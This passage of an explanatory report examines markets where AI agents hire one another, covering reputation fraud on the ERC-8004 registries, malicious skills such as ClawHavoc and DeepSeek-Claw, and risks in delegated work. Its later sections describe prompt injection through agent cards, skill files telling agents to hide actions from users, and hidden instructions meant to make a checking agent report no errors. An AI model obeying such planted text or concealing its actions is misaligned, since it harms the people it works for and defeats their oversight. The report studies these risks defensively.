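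Either motive could lead a bank to block outside agents. The motives would be easier to distinguish once banks could reliably identify an outside agent and confirm its user's permission. A bank that cared mainly about security could then admit agents that met a published standard, while a bank protecting its deposits would still have reason to keep them out, or to let only its own agent move money. Banks can also earn income from access. PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* reports that JPMorgan's 2025 dispute with Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, ended in an agreement under which JPMorgan receives payment for access to data.

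Other businesses are blocking AI agents too. Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026, saying that it seemed to capture and store customers' login details. According to National Law Review, Delta and Yelp have also blocked AI agents. If a few such businesses refuse a small company's shopping or finance agent, that could matter more to the company than how good the agent is. The pump firm could avoid its bank's rules by giving its agent a prepaid card or a stablecoin wallet, but the company that issues the card or wallet then becomes another gatekeeper.

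### Can common protocols prevent lock-in?

If every agent used the same language to describe itself, accept work and prove its identity, the pump firm could replace its agent or its supplier without rebuilding everything else. Rival AI companies also have an interest in this, because an agent that can't communicate with others is less useful. OpenAI argues that without shared conventions and neutral governance, agents could split into groups that can't work together.

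Companies have put several of the necessary pieces under shared control. The Agentic AI Foundation houses A2A, and in October 2026 it took on four more projects from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects* that they include Agent Skills, the format for packaging new abilities. An agent's operator can therefore write a skill once and use it with different companies' products.

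In November the Linux Foundation took in Agent Name Service, an open standard for finding agents and verifying who they are. GoDaddy's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring Verifiable Identity and Discovery* (2026) explains that the standard builds on the web's existing domain name system and has the support of 11 organisations. Later that month, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that rival AI companies were working together on protocols to let their agents communicate.

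Meta and Sierra, a company that makes customer service agents, are developing a protocol called Poppy that addresses the banks' complaint. According to Hong, it would let a personal agent identify itself to a business and get the customer's permission. The agent would then not need to pose as the customer by using a password.

These standards make it easier to leave a dominant company, but they don't oblige anyone to do business with outsiders. JPMorgan could adopt Poppy, recognise every agent and still refuse to deal with any of them. Similarly, anyone can run a mail server, and messages pass freely between providers, but a few companies host most people's mailboxes and use spam filters to decide which messages get through.

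An open protocol also doesn't remove every obstacle to switching marketplaces. If a translation agent has earned 5,000 ratings on one marketplace and can't take them elsewhere, it will probably accept a higher commission rather than start again from zero. The public feedback registry in ERC-8004 could make ratings portable, but only if other marketplaces trust its data.

### What would show that the market is staying open?

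There are good reasons to expect competition. A new supplier costs little to set up. GV expects specialists to survive because no one company will build the best agent for every field, and notes that rivals can copy features quickly. It also doubts that personal data will tie people to one agent, because moving preferences and purchase history to a new service is a tedious job that AI does well. This contradicts von Thun's argument about lock-in. GV invests in start-ups and so has reason to be optimistic about newcomers, but someone could easily test its claim about personal data by asking a new agent to move a user's history from Muse or Copilot, then checking how much arrives and whether the old provider allows the transfer.

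Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit the power of model companies. A supplier that runs one doesn't need another company's permission to keep using it, although it still has to pay for computing. In AI-Work's test of eight language models, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B won the largest market share, 15.0%, compared with 14.2% for GPT-5. That is encouraging evidence that an open model can compete, but the test couldn't have shown one agent taking over, because the rules limited each agent to three of the 16 jobs in a round, or about 19%.

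Better evidence would start with market shares grouped by owner and by the model each agent runs on. The x402 payment records can't provide these shares because so many payments are between linked wallets. Marketplaces know who owns the agents they list, and suppliers could tell them which models those agents run on.

Evidence on how newcomers fare would also help. If new translation agents that do good work regularly win jobs within a few weeks at close to the usual price, the established agents have limited power. If newcomers have to work at a loss for a year, or can't get listed at all, low start-up costs do little to limit that power. Researchers could measure this by entering identical agents under new and established names, if the marketplace agreed.

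Prices would also be informative. A marketplace that raises its commission from 5% to 15% and loses almost no suppliers probably has no serious rival. Among suppliers, it would be a warning sign if prices stayed high while computing got cheaper, especially if they then fell as soon as one seller changed its model or instructions. High prices alone would be weak evidence, because a supplier might be charging for better work or a guarantee.

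## Can an agent tell a reliable supplier from a fraudulent one?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that an agent usually can't tell a reliable supplier from a fraudulent one by its public rating alone. In the largest open rating system that researchers have studied, removing reviews from wallets that appear to work together would leave most of the rated agents with no reviews.

A reputation score should help a client predict how well a supplier will do the next job. It should also give the supplier a reason to do that job well, because a bad review would drive away later clients. It can do neither if new identities are easy to create. A supplier that has cheated can return under a new name, and one party can write many reviews under fake identities, known as Sybils. Friedman and Resnick showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that honest newcomers suffer too. Clients can't distinguish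 them from returning cheats, so newcomers have to accept worse terms until they build up a record.

The more expensive a good reputation is to replace, the more a bad review deters cheating. Suppose a careful Polish translation costs the supplier $25 in computing and sells for $30. An honest supplier earns $5, while one that delivers gibberish keeps almost the whole $30. Cheating therefore earns about $25 more, so it is profitable unless the supplier loses at least five future jobs because of the bad review. If the supplier can get a new name with good reviews for a few cents, it loses almost nothing.

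### How three invented reviews can beat an honest record

AI-Work, the simulated job market, rates suppliers with a standard method called a discounted Beta score. In the general form that Chiu and colleagues give, the score is

R = (r + Wa) / (r + s + W).

As before, r is the total quality of past jobs, s is their total shortfall and a is a newcomer's starting score. The prior strength W, which was 1 in the earlier version, is the number of reviews the starting score is worth. Before adding each new job, the platform multiplies r and s by the forgetting factor λ, so older jobs count for less.

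With W = 1, a = 0.5 and λ = 0.85, a new supplier that invents one perfect review has r = 1, and its score rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A second invented review raises r to 1.85 and the score to about 0.82, and a third raises the score to about 0.86. The score of the established supplier from the earlier example, whose work has quality 0.9, levels off at about 0.85, so a newcomer that has never had a client now ranks above an agent with hundreds of honest reviews. If the newcomer then delivers two worthless jobs, its score drops to 0.64 and then back to about 0.50. By then it has collected two fees and can invent three more reviews under a new name.

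Giving the starting score more weight helps a little. With W = 10, the honest supplier levels off at 0.66 and the cheat needs eight invented reviews to overtake it. This example illustrates the weakness and is not the formula of any live registry. AI-Work doesn't have this problem because its platform measures the quality of every job and nobody can submit a review.

### How ERC-8004 is meant to work

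The best-known attempt at a public reputation system for agents is ERC-8004, which went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents* says its designers came from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Coinbase and Google. The standard has three registries, and each blockchain that adopts it gets its own set.

The identity registry gives an agent a number and links it to a file that describes its services and how to reach them. The number is a token that its owner can sell, so a fraudster could buy a good record instead of building one. The registry also doesn't record which model an agent runs on. A developer raised this on Ethereum's discussion forum, pointing out that agents can behave very differently depending on the model.

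The reputation registry holds clients' reviews. Each review is a number with up to two labels for what the number measures, such as "uptime". The reviewer can add a link to a file with more detail, such as proof of payment. Anyone can review an agent except its owner and those the owner has authorised to run it.

The validation registry is for jobs where a review isn't enough. A supplier asks for an independent check of its work, and the checker records the result. One kind of checker repeats the job and stands to lose a deposit if its answer is wrong. Under the standard, protection should grow with the value at risk, and Ethereum's examples range from ordering a pizza to making a medical diagnosis.

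The pump firm's agent would look up a translator in the identity registry, read reviews of its work and check whether anyone had validated its earlier jobs. After the job, the agent would add its own review. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) found no working validation registry on the three blockchains it studied up to 13 May 2026, so a client there had only the reviews to go on.

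Under Ethereum's first draft, from August 2025, a supplier had to authorise each client before that client could leave a review. A dishonest supplier could have authorised clients it had invented. The live version doesn't require authorisation, so strangers can also post bad reviews of agents they have never hired.

### What the registries contained

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and review on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, 173,473 agents in all.

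| Xiong and colleagues' findings | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with reviews | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of reviewed agents with no valid reviews left | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
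| Median cost of posting one review | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Most registered agents have little more than an ID number. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a description file. On BNB Smart Chain, most had a link, but tens of thousands of agents shared the same sentence about being a trading agent. Reserving a name before launching a service is legitimate, and some platforms register names in bulk for their users. It is harder to explain why people reviewed 11,800 agents on Base that had no description file.

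To find coordinated reviewers, the researchers looked at where each reviewer's wallet first got its money. Someone has to send a new wallet a little cryptocurrency so it can pay network fees. The researchers flagged reviewers whose wallets traced back to the same first funder, directly or through a chain of other wallets.

Xiong and colleagues then removed the flagged reviews and recalculated the scores. Across the three blockchains, 28,425 of the 34,461 reviewed agents (82%) were left without a score.

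As with x402 payments, a shared funder doesn't prove fraud, because a company or an exchange can fund many people's wallets. But some of the flagged groups behaved in ways that are hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a perfect score of 100. After that, 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with a common funder posted 21,863 reviews, about three quarters of all reviews on that blockchain.

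On Ethereum, the flagged reviews raised agents' scores. Where an agent had both flagged and unflagged reviews, removing the flagged ones lowered its score by a median of 11 points out of 100, and by about 16 points for agents that offered a service a client might hire. On the other two blockchains, the flagged reviews gave lower scores on average than the rest. Nearly three quarters of the 21,863 reviews from the group of 20 wallets gave a score of 70, an unlikely choice for promoting an agent. The researchers think automated programs were filling the registry with reviews. Their study doesn't show that any client lost money as a result.

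### Why the scores can't be trusted

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that a trustworthy score has to meet, and found that the registry met none of them.

The reviews behind a score should measure the same thing on the same scale, a condition called commensurability. In the registry, a number can be a star rating, a percentage, a yes or no, or an agent's revenue in dollars. Labels are supposed to distinguish these, but reviewers use the same label differently. On Ethereum, some reviewers using the label "review" scored out of five and others out of a hundred, so a 5 could be the best possible score or a terrible one. For agents registered on more than one blockchain, scores on different blockchains were also unrelated, which would be surprising if they measured the quality of the agents' work.

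A few dishonest reviews shouldn't be able to move a score very far, which is robustness. The registry's own summary function takes a plain average and accepts numbers as large as 10^38. If an agent has n reviews with an average of m, one review can move the average to any target t if its value is

v = (n + 1)t − nm.

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9. A single review of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero.

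Limiting review scores to between 0 and 100 would stop this trick, but fake perfect reviews could still raise an agent's average more slowly. If an agent has n reviews averaging m, raising its average to t takes n(t − m)/(100 − t) reviews of 100, rounded up. For example, an agent with four reviews averaging 80 needs four fake ones to reach 90. The typical agent in the registry needed only one, because most have so few reviews.

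Groundedness means that each review comes from a real transaction. Between 98.7% and 100% of reviews, depending on the blockchain, included no evidence of a payment or a job. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never sent the kind of USDC payment that x402 uses, so few of them could have made such a payment and left it out of their review.

Reviews that claimed a proof of payment weren't clearly more reliable. On Base, 770 reviews made this claim, and 92.6% of them came from flagged reviewers. The researchers conclude that such claims mean little because nobody checks them. Yet in their own records, 669 of the proofs pointed to real payments, nearly all made to one escrow service. At least 612 reviews therefore came from flagged wallets that had paid for something. Either people were hiring their own agents to earn reviews, or some flagged reviewers were genuine customers whose wallets a platform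 had funded.

The last condition, economic soundness, is that faking a score must cost more than anyone could gain from it. Posting a review on Base costs about a quarter of a cent. Among agents there with traceable payments, the typical one had earned 70 cents, 259 times as much. Sums this small may explain why large-scale fraud hasn't appeared. But the cost of a review doesn't rise with the size of the job, so three invented reviews on Base would cost less than a cent whether the supplier wanted a 70-cent job or a $30 translation.

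### The designers' answer

The designers wanted to publish reviews in a common format and let other companies build better scores from them, including scores for the reviewers. They never intended clients to rely on an average of everyone's reviews. Ethereum's text warns that such an average is open to Sybil attacks, and the live summary function requires the client to list the reviewers it wants to count.

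Xiong and colleagues shared their findings with the Ethereum team and revised their paper after hearing back, though the paper doesn't report what the team said. They accept that the open design was deliberate, but argue that the services for rating reviewers haven't appeared and that any such service would have to work from the same unreliable reviews.

Both points are fair. If five other pump makers published their wallet addresses, the pump firm could count only their reviews, and a million fake ones would make no difference. But the firm would be relying on what it already knew about those companies, and a client new to a market doesn't know whose reviews to count.

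### Would better scoring fix this?

Some remedies that Xiong and colleagues propose are simple. A registry could hide agents that have no working service and set a fixed scale for each label. These changes would make honest reviews easier to use but do little about dishonest ones.

They also suggest replacing the average with a median and limiting how much one reviewer counts. One wallet on Base had reviewed the same agent 1,181 times. To control a median, a cheat needs about as many reviews as everyone else combined. The average reviewed agent on Base had about four reviews, so five fake ones from separate wallets would be enough, and they would cost less than two cents in total.

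*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on Ethereum's research forum, would penalise agents with few reviews. It halves the score of an agent with one review and gives full weight only at 1,024. This would seriously hinder honest newcomers, but a cheat could buy 1,024 reviews on Base for about $2.76.

Requiring proof of payment would make fake reviews more expensive only if the cheat couldn't recover the payment. On x402, a cheat can pay from one of its wallets to another and keep nearly all the money. It can't recover a marketplace fee this way. If a marketplace took 5% of every $30 job, three fake reviews would cost $4.50, still well below the $30 the cheat could take from its first real client.

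A deposit could make cheating more expensive. In a design that AgentBond, a blockchain project, posted on Ethereum's forum, the supplier locks up its own money before starting, and the client receives it if the supplier fails. AgentBond also scores suppliers. The amount of fictitious trade on x402 suggests that such scores can be faked, although AgentBond's builders say theirs can't be because it is based entirely on blockchain transactions. Even if the score is false, the deposit protects the client as long as whoever judges the dispute is honest and competent.

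Xiong and colleagues would also treat all wallets with the same funder as one reviewer. This would catch careless groups like the 80 wallets on Base. A cheat who knew the rule could fund each wallet by a different route.

*AgentValve* (2026) takes another approach, in which trust can only come from agents that already have it. Each agent decides how much trust to extend to the others it knows. A cheat can create a thousand accounts that vouch for one another, but the accounts can't increase the total trust that honest agents extend to the group. If that total is $50, the thousand accounts have to share it. The drawback is that an honest newcomer has to persuade another agent to be the first to trust it.

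In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard (2026) keeps the discounted Beta score but asks reviewers for evidence and gives less weight to scores backed by little of it. Chard tested the system in simulations against reviewers who lie or collude, and against agents that hide bad behaviour behind good. These tests are useful, but the simulated cheats follow a script and so can't study the rules and change tactics as real ones can.

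### What happened on platforms for people

Experience with human sellers suggests that reputation can work. *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which an established dealer sold matched lots of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more for the lots sold under his usual name.

Restricting who can write a review also helps. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier compared two travel sites in *Promotional Reviews* (2014). Expedia accepted hotel reviews only from people who had booked through it, while TripAdvisor accepted them from anyone. Hotels whose neighbours had the most to gain from cheating received more bad reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia. Posting a fake review on Expedia required paying for a booking, which cost far more than a quarter of a cent.

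Even real customers' ratings can become uninformative. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that the share of perfect ratings on a large freelance platform rose from about a third to about 85% in six years. The work hadn't improved nearly that much. Clients didn't want to hurt a freelancer's prospects, and as high ratings became normal, anything lower did more damage. Clients were more candid in private feedback, but those scores also started to rise once the platform began showing their averages to other clients. On Airbnb, Zervas, Proserpio and Byers found that nearly 95% of properties had an average of 4.5 or 5 stars.

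An agent needn't feel awkward about giving a low score, which could slow this kind of inflation. But suppliers can still retaliate, so a principal might tell its agent to be generous. Nobody seems to have measured whether genuine reviews by agents drift upwards in the same way.

Measures of popularity are no safer than reviews. *Reputation Radar #12* (2026), a security company's newsletter, describes an operation that faked hundreds of millions of downloads on npm, a public library of software packages, to make harmful packages look trustworthy.

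### When to check the work instead

Reviewers can only report what they notice. The pump firm's agent could honestly give a translator full marks for a manual that arrived on time and looked right, because nobody at the firm reads Polish. A hundred clients who couldn't read Polish either would produce an excellent score even if the translator had changed 6 bar to 60. A rating of accuracy is meaningful only if someone has checked the translation.

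Rare but expensive faults are also hard to detect from a score. In the earlier example, a check cost $1.50 and caught eight faults out of ten, and an undetected fault cost the firm $100. The check therefore saves money if more than about 1.9% of translations have a fault. To be 95% sure that a supplier's rate is lower than that, the firm would need to see about 160 jobs without a fault, all from real clients able to recognize a fault, but the average reviewed agent on Base has about four reviews of any kind.

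Even with honest reviews, AI-Work's formula couldn't distinguish a supplier with a 1% fault rate from one with a 3% fault rate. With a forgetting factor of 0.85, a supplier's entire history never counts for more than about seven recent jobs, which is far too few to detect the difference. A longer memory would make the difference easier to detect, but it would also give more weight to work done before the supplier changed its model.

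Reputation is more useful when mistakes cost little and are easy to notice. If a fault cost the pump firm $5 instead of $100, the same check would be worth buying only if more than 37.5% of jobs were faulty. A rough score can identify suppliers that bad, provided the reviews are real. The firm knows its own reviews are real, so its agent should keep a private record of every supplier it has used. The agent could start a new supplier on small jobs and check all of them. It should check the first large job just as carefully, because a supplier may do small jobs well in order to cheat on a large one.

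## What harm can an unvetted agent do?

The pump firm's agent plans to spend $40 on hiring strangers to translate and check a manual. A dishonest supplier could cost the firm far more by stealing its files, taking over its computers or delivering work with a hidden fault. The best-documented harm so far comes from skills and other add-ons that people and agents install. Nobody seems to have documented a case in which an agent hired another company's agent and the supplier robbed it, perhaps because so little of this hiring happens yet.

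### Before hiring: misleading agent cards

The firm's agent first reads the cards in which suppliers describe themselves. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list ten ways a card can mislead the agent. Three of them influence the choice of supplier: a direct order to the client's model, an unsupported accuracy figure, and a request that the screening software mark the card as safe.

Another three misrepresent the work. A card can advertise a job that the agent doesn't do. It can list jobs that are harmless separately but together give the supplier more power than the client intended. It can include a job unrelated to the agent's stated purpose, such as a weather agent that moves cryptocurrency. The remaining four hide something from a checker, such as planted text or the address where the work will really go.

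If the client's model accepts such a card as true, the firm's agent sends its manual to the attacker. The attacker could publish the card under a new name or break into a real company's website and replace its card. A break-in is more dangerous because clients may already have approved that company as a supplier.

Checking the card's signature would reveal a replacement made without the company's signing key, but a dishonest supplier can sign its own false claims. Ordinary software has the same weakness. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (May 2026)* (2026), from the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, describes tampered installers for a program called Daemon Tools that came from the maker's own website with valid signatures. Researchers counted thousands of infection attempts.

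Most of the real cards looked harmless. Two people independently labelled the 310 cards that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had found across 36.1 million domains, then settled their 10 disagreements by discussion. They judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card belonged to Einstein, an agent that analyses cryptocurrencies. Its otherwise ordinary marketing text included a line that Einstein should be the top recommendation whenever an agent recommended such tools. This could win Einstein undeserved business, but it isn't theft. The labels cover only the text of the cards, so an agent with an honest-looking card could still misbehave once hired.

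The researchers also tested whether a language model could screen cards before the client's agent acts on them. They planted each of the ten attacks separately in 60 of the benign cards, making 600 altered versions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. In a second test, with 260 invented cards, the share of attacks caught by nine models ranged from 25.8% for Mistral Nemo, a small open model, to 92.3% for GPT-5.5, which again did best.

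Screening was less accurate on the cards as the researchers found them. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards but also flagged 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its alarms were false. Another small model, Phi-4, caught all 28 but flagged 46.5% of the benign cards, so a client that relied on it would turn away almost half of the honest suppliers.

The 97.0% figure is probably higher than a marketplace would achieve in practice, because the planted attacks didn't change in response to the screening. The test measured whether a screener detected an attack, not whether the attack would have worked on a hiring agent. In Magentic Marketplace, the success of attacks varied greatly from model to model.

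### What gets installed

A malicious skill can do more damage than a malicious card because it can include code that runs on the user's computer. Suppose the pump firm's agent installs a skill that extracts the text from the manual's page layout. The skill gets the same access as the user, so its author doesn't have to break in. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says a skill can also act through any account the agent is logged in to.

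The translation agent may have its own skills, which the client can't see. If one of those skills steals files, the pump firm's manual leaks even though both sides of the deal were honest.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how common malicious skills are. In January 2026, the researchers collected 98,380 skills from two registries that index public code. They used software to search the files for patterns from known attacks, which identified 4,287 suspicious skills. They then ran these in sealed test environments stocked with fake passwords and keys, and 762 behaved in ways that called for review. Two researchers reviewed those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

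One of the 157 confirmed malicious skills posed as a calculator and gave an attacker remote control of the computer. Another handled email and secretly sent the attacker a copy of every message. A single actor produced about 85 of the skills (54.1%) from templates that imitated known brands. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them, but removal doesn't uninstall existing copies.

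Liu, Chen and colleagues found 84.2% of the flaws in the skills' plain-language instruction files and 8.5% in executable code. An agent reads such a file as guidance from its owner and may obey it. Some files contained instructions to hide the agent's actions from the user. A virus scanner that looks only for harmful code would miss these instructions because they are written in ordinary English.

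The true number of malicious skills in the collection is higher than 157. The researchers re-examined a tenth of the suspicious skills they hadn't confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed, which suggests roughly 80 more in total. Another 93.2% contained triggers that the test had never set off, so their behavior under other conditions is uncertain.

### Why one study found 157 and another found thousands

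An earlier study, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reported a much higher figure. It found at least one vulnerability in 8,126 of 31,132 skills (26.1%). The two studies share several authors and drew on the same two registries a month apart, but they measured different things.

| | Liu, Wang and colleagues | Liu, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Skills examined | 31,132 | 98,380 |
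| Collected | December 2025 | January 2026 |
| Question | Do the files contain anything risky? | Is the skill deliberately harmful? |
| Method | Software read the files | Software read the files, then researchers ran the suspicious skills and reviewed the results |
| Skills found | 8,126 (26.1%) | 157 (0.16%) |

Liu, Wang and colleagues used "vulnerability" for deliberate malice, careless programming and patterns that could become dangerous, because their software couldn't distinguish between them. A skill counted as vulnerable if it installed another package without specifying the version, which is poor practice but common. Skills for security testing had the highest rate, 67.4%, and many of them have to handle passwords or probe for weaknesses to do that testing.

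The same study reports that 5.2% of skills, about 1,600, had severe patterns that strongly suggest malicious intent. That figure probably overstates how many were malicious, because the researchers decided in advance which patterns were severe, and the software applied the list without checking what a skill did. In the later study, at most 1.1% of the skills flagged by the best method that only read files turned out to be malicious.

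Both figures matter to the pump firm. The smaller is a minimum for how many skills in the later study were meant to do harm. The larger includes skills by honest authors whose mistakes could let an attacker in. Liu, Wang and colleagues also describe a "consent gap" between what users approve and what a skill does. Someone who approves a skill for making animated images may be thinking only of images, but the approval can also let the skill read files, download programs and contact other computers without asking again. Security researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated the danger in December 2025 with an image skill that installed ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

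### ClawHavoc and DeepSeek-Claw

Malicious skills were far more common on ClawHub, a new marketplace for OpenClaw skills. OpenClaw is a personal AI assistant that people run on their own computers. Oren Yomtov of Koi Security, working with an OpenClaw assistant, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious. According to SC Media, 335 of the malicious skills seemed to belong to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

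The skills posed as useful tools, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a video summariser. Their instructions required the user to install other software first, which on Apple computers was Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data. The attack exploited users' habit of installing such prerequisites, which a lot of legitimate software also needs. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 such skills between 27 January and 1 February alone.

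Later counts were higher. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites Cisco's March statement that the campaign had planted over 800 skills, roughly 20% of ClawHub. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* traces its total to 12 accounts, one of which uploaded 677 skills. It adds that anyone with an account more than a week old on the code-sharing site GitHub could publish on ClawHub. These counts come from different dates and overlap, so they can't be added together.

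The contrast with the 0.16% arose partly because a few attackers had flooded a young and popular marketplace. The overall number of malicious skills is therefore a poor guide to the risk in any one marketplace. A firm's chance of installing a malicious skill depends on which marketplace it uses and whether anyone has recently targeted that marketplace.

A case from spring 2026 is closer to what could happen when no person is watching. *Malicious OpenClaw Skill Distributes Remcos RAT and GhostLoader* (Wani, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler found in March. Attackers had published an OpenClaw skill called DeepSeek-Claw, which borrowed the name of a well-known Chinese AI company. It installed Remcos, which gives an attacker remote control of a computer, and a second malicious program called GhostLoader. *Malicious OpenClaw skill spreads Remcos RAT & GhostLoader* (Salivio,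 2026) explains that an agent reading the skill's file could carry out the installation steps automatically. An agent that follows instructions step by step might not question an extra download, as a person might have done when ClawHavoc's video summariser required one.

The DeepSeek-Claw campaign compromised developers' computers, according to a CERT-EU brief, and may also have given attackers access to the services connected to them. In a separate incident described in the same brief, attackers got into about 3,800 of GitHub's internal code repositories after an employee installed one malicious code editor extension.

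Thieves also target the keys that agents use to pay for their models. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (June 2026)* (2026) reports that at least 15 add-ons posing as AI coding assistants, which may have been installed nearly 70,000 times, stole such keys. If the translation agent's operator lost a key this way, the thief could run up the operator's computing bill.

### Harmless skills that cause harm together

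Even if every skill is checked separately, an agent can still cause harm by combining them. Suppose one skill loads a program's settings, which include passwords, and another sends whatever it receives to an outside address. Many businesses need both. An agent that uses them in the same task may send the passwords out, although neither author intended harm.

In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this risk with 4,000 public skills. They chose eight kinds of harm, including stealing login details, destroying files and leaving a permanent way into a computer. For each kind, they selected 70 pairs of skills that together could cause it, and gave an agent an innocent task with both skills available. They counted a case as harmful only if the damage happened in the sealed test environment, regardless of what the agent reported.

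The selected pairs of skills, when unmodified, caused the harm in 17.0% of cases, compared with 3.1% for pairs chosen at random and 7.1% for pairs chosen because their subject was related to the harm. Yet about 98% of the selected skills passed each of three security scanners when scanned one at a time. When the researchers made small changes to both skills in a selected pair, the rate of harm rose to 52.3%, and more than nine in ten of the changed skills still passed.

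The researchers searched for pairs that would fit together, so the 17.0% doesn't measure an ordinary user's risk. The result for random pairs is closer to that risk, but it comes from a laboratory agent and covers only two skills at a time. The choice of model also mattered. In another test, where the task gave the agent some help connecting the skills, unmodified pairs caused harm in 27.9% of cases with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% with OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini.

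Testing every combination of skills quickly becomes impractical. A marketplace with 4,000 skills can test each one in 4,000 checks but would need about 8 million checks to test every pair, and an agent may use five or ten skills on a job. The pump firm has even less chance of spotting a bad combination, because the skills may belong to different agents. For example, the translation agent might load the settings, and an agent further down the delegation chain might send the data.

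### During the work: leaks and borrowed access

To get its manual translated, the firm has to let the supplier read it. The supplier's operator could keep a copy and sell it, and the firm might never find out because the original is still there and the translation arrives on time. In their paper on delegation, Tomašev and colleagues list data theft first among the things a malicious supplier could do, but they don't measure how often it happens.

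A thief can also afford to charge less than an honest supplier. Suppose a rival would pay $500 for the manual's drawings of an unreleased pump. A supplier that planned to sell them could do the translation for free and still make money, while an honest one has to cover its computing costs. The thief would have good reason to translate well, because high ratings bring in more clients with more files. Since reviewers wouldn't know that anything had been stolen, a client that looks for low prices and good ratings could prefer the thief.

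The risk grows if the firm gives the supplier access to its whole document folder, perhaps because the manual's diagrams are stored there. The supplier could then read and change invoices and customer lists.

This can go wrong even if the supplier is honest. Tomašev and colleagues discuss the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into misusing its legitimate access. An attacker could plant an instruction on a web page of Polish technical terms that the translation agent consults. If the agent obeyed, it would open the firm's invoices and send them to the attacker. The firm's document store would let the agent open them because its request came with valid permission.

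A breach outside agent markets shows how attackers can exploit the access that customers give a vendor. In June 2026 attackers broke into Klue, a business software company whose customers had connected it to their Salesforce accounts, which store sales records. The attackers used the access tokens that Klue held to take the customers' data. According to the newsletter Cybersecurity News Digester, Klue deactivated the tokens, Salesforce cut off Klue's app, and the attackers threatened to publish the stolen data. Several of the affected customers were cybersecurity companies.

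An agent market could make this kind of theft more damaging. A popular translation agent might have access to thousands of clients' folders, so one successful attack would expose them all. The pump firm faces a smaller version of Klue's problem each time it forgets to withdraw a permission after a job.

### Hidden faults in the delivered work

A supplier can also do harm through the work itself. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish two kinds of deliberate fault. In the first, the supplier subtly corrupts the result so that the client's project fails. A competitor that took the job under another name could deliberately change 6 bar to 60, and the error would look the same as the careless one that the checking agent caught earlier.

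The second kind is a backdoor, a hidden weakness that the supplier or somebody else can use later. The delivered work does everything the client asked for, so the client accepts it, pays and leaves a good review. Software offers many more opportunities for this than a manual does. If the pump firm hired an agent to build an ordering page for its Polish distributors, the page could process every order correctly and still contain a hidden login for its maker. The firm would test that orders go through, but it would have no reason to check for a login it hadn't asked for.

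Attackers have already hidden faults like these in public software packages. In May 2026, according to CERT-EU, Microsoft reported that someone had tampered with a package for using models from the French AI company Mistral. A program that loaded the tampered version also ran code that stole login details. The code could also destroy data, but only on computers in Israel or Iran, so a user elsewhere could have run the package for weeks without seeing any sign of this ability.

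In the same month, a group called TeamPCP planted malicious updates in over 160 packages from two public software libraries. Many programmers had used those packages safely before. An agent that trusts a skill or a supplier because last month's version was fine is likewise assuming that the next version will be safe too.

These packages show that attackers use hidden faults, but they reached their users through public libraries, so they are not evidence that hired agents have delivered any. Language models add a new risk because an attacker can also target the checker. A supplier could hide an instruction in the finished manual for the checking agent to report no errors, a threat that Tomašev and colleagues list. The firm would then have paid $10 for a check that made it trust the bad translation more.

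### When the client is the attacker

Suppliers are also at risk, and Tomašev and colleagues list several ways a client could harm them. A client could write the job description so that the supplier's model breaks its own rules, or send harmless-looking jobs to find weaknesses in the supplier's defences. It could also place many orders and use the answers to work out the supplier's private instructions or train a copy of its agent. A translation company that spent a year refining its agent could lose that advantage to a customer who paid for a few hundred pages. A rival could also pose as a client and report failures that never happened.

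A client can also hire someone to harm a third party. The best evidence comes from RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people for jobs such as deliveries, photographs and phone calls. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 paid tasks publicly visible on 20 February. Clients posted 99 of them (32.7%) through software instead of the website, 47 over MCP and 52 through another programming interface.

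Two researchers labelled the tasks independently and sorted the abusive ones into six classes.

| Class of abuse | Tasks | Median pay per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting and checking facts | 12 | $10 | Phoning a public library and reporting the answers |
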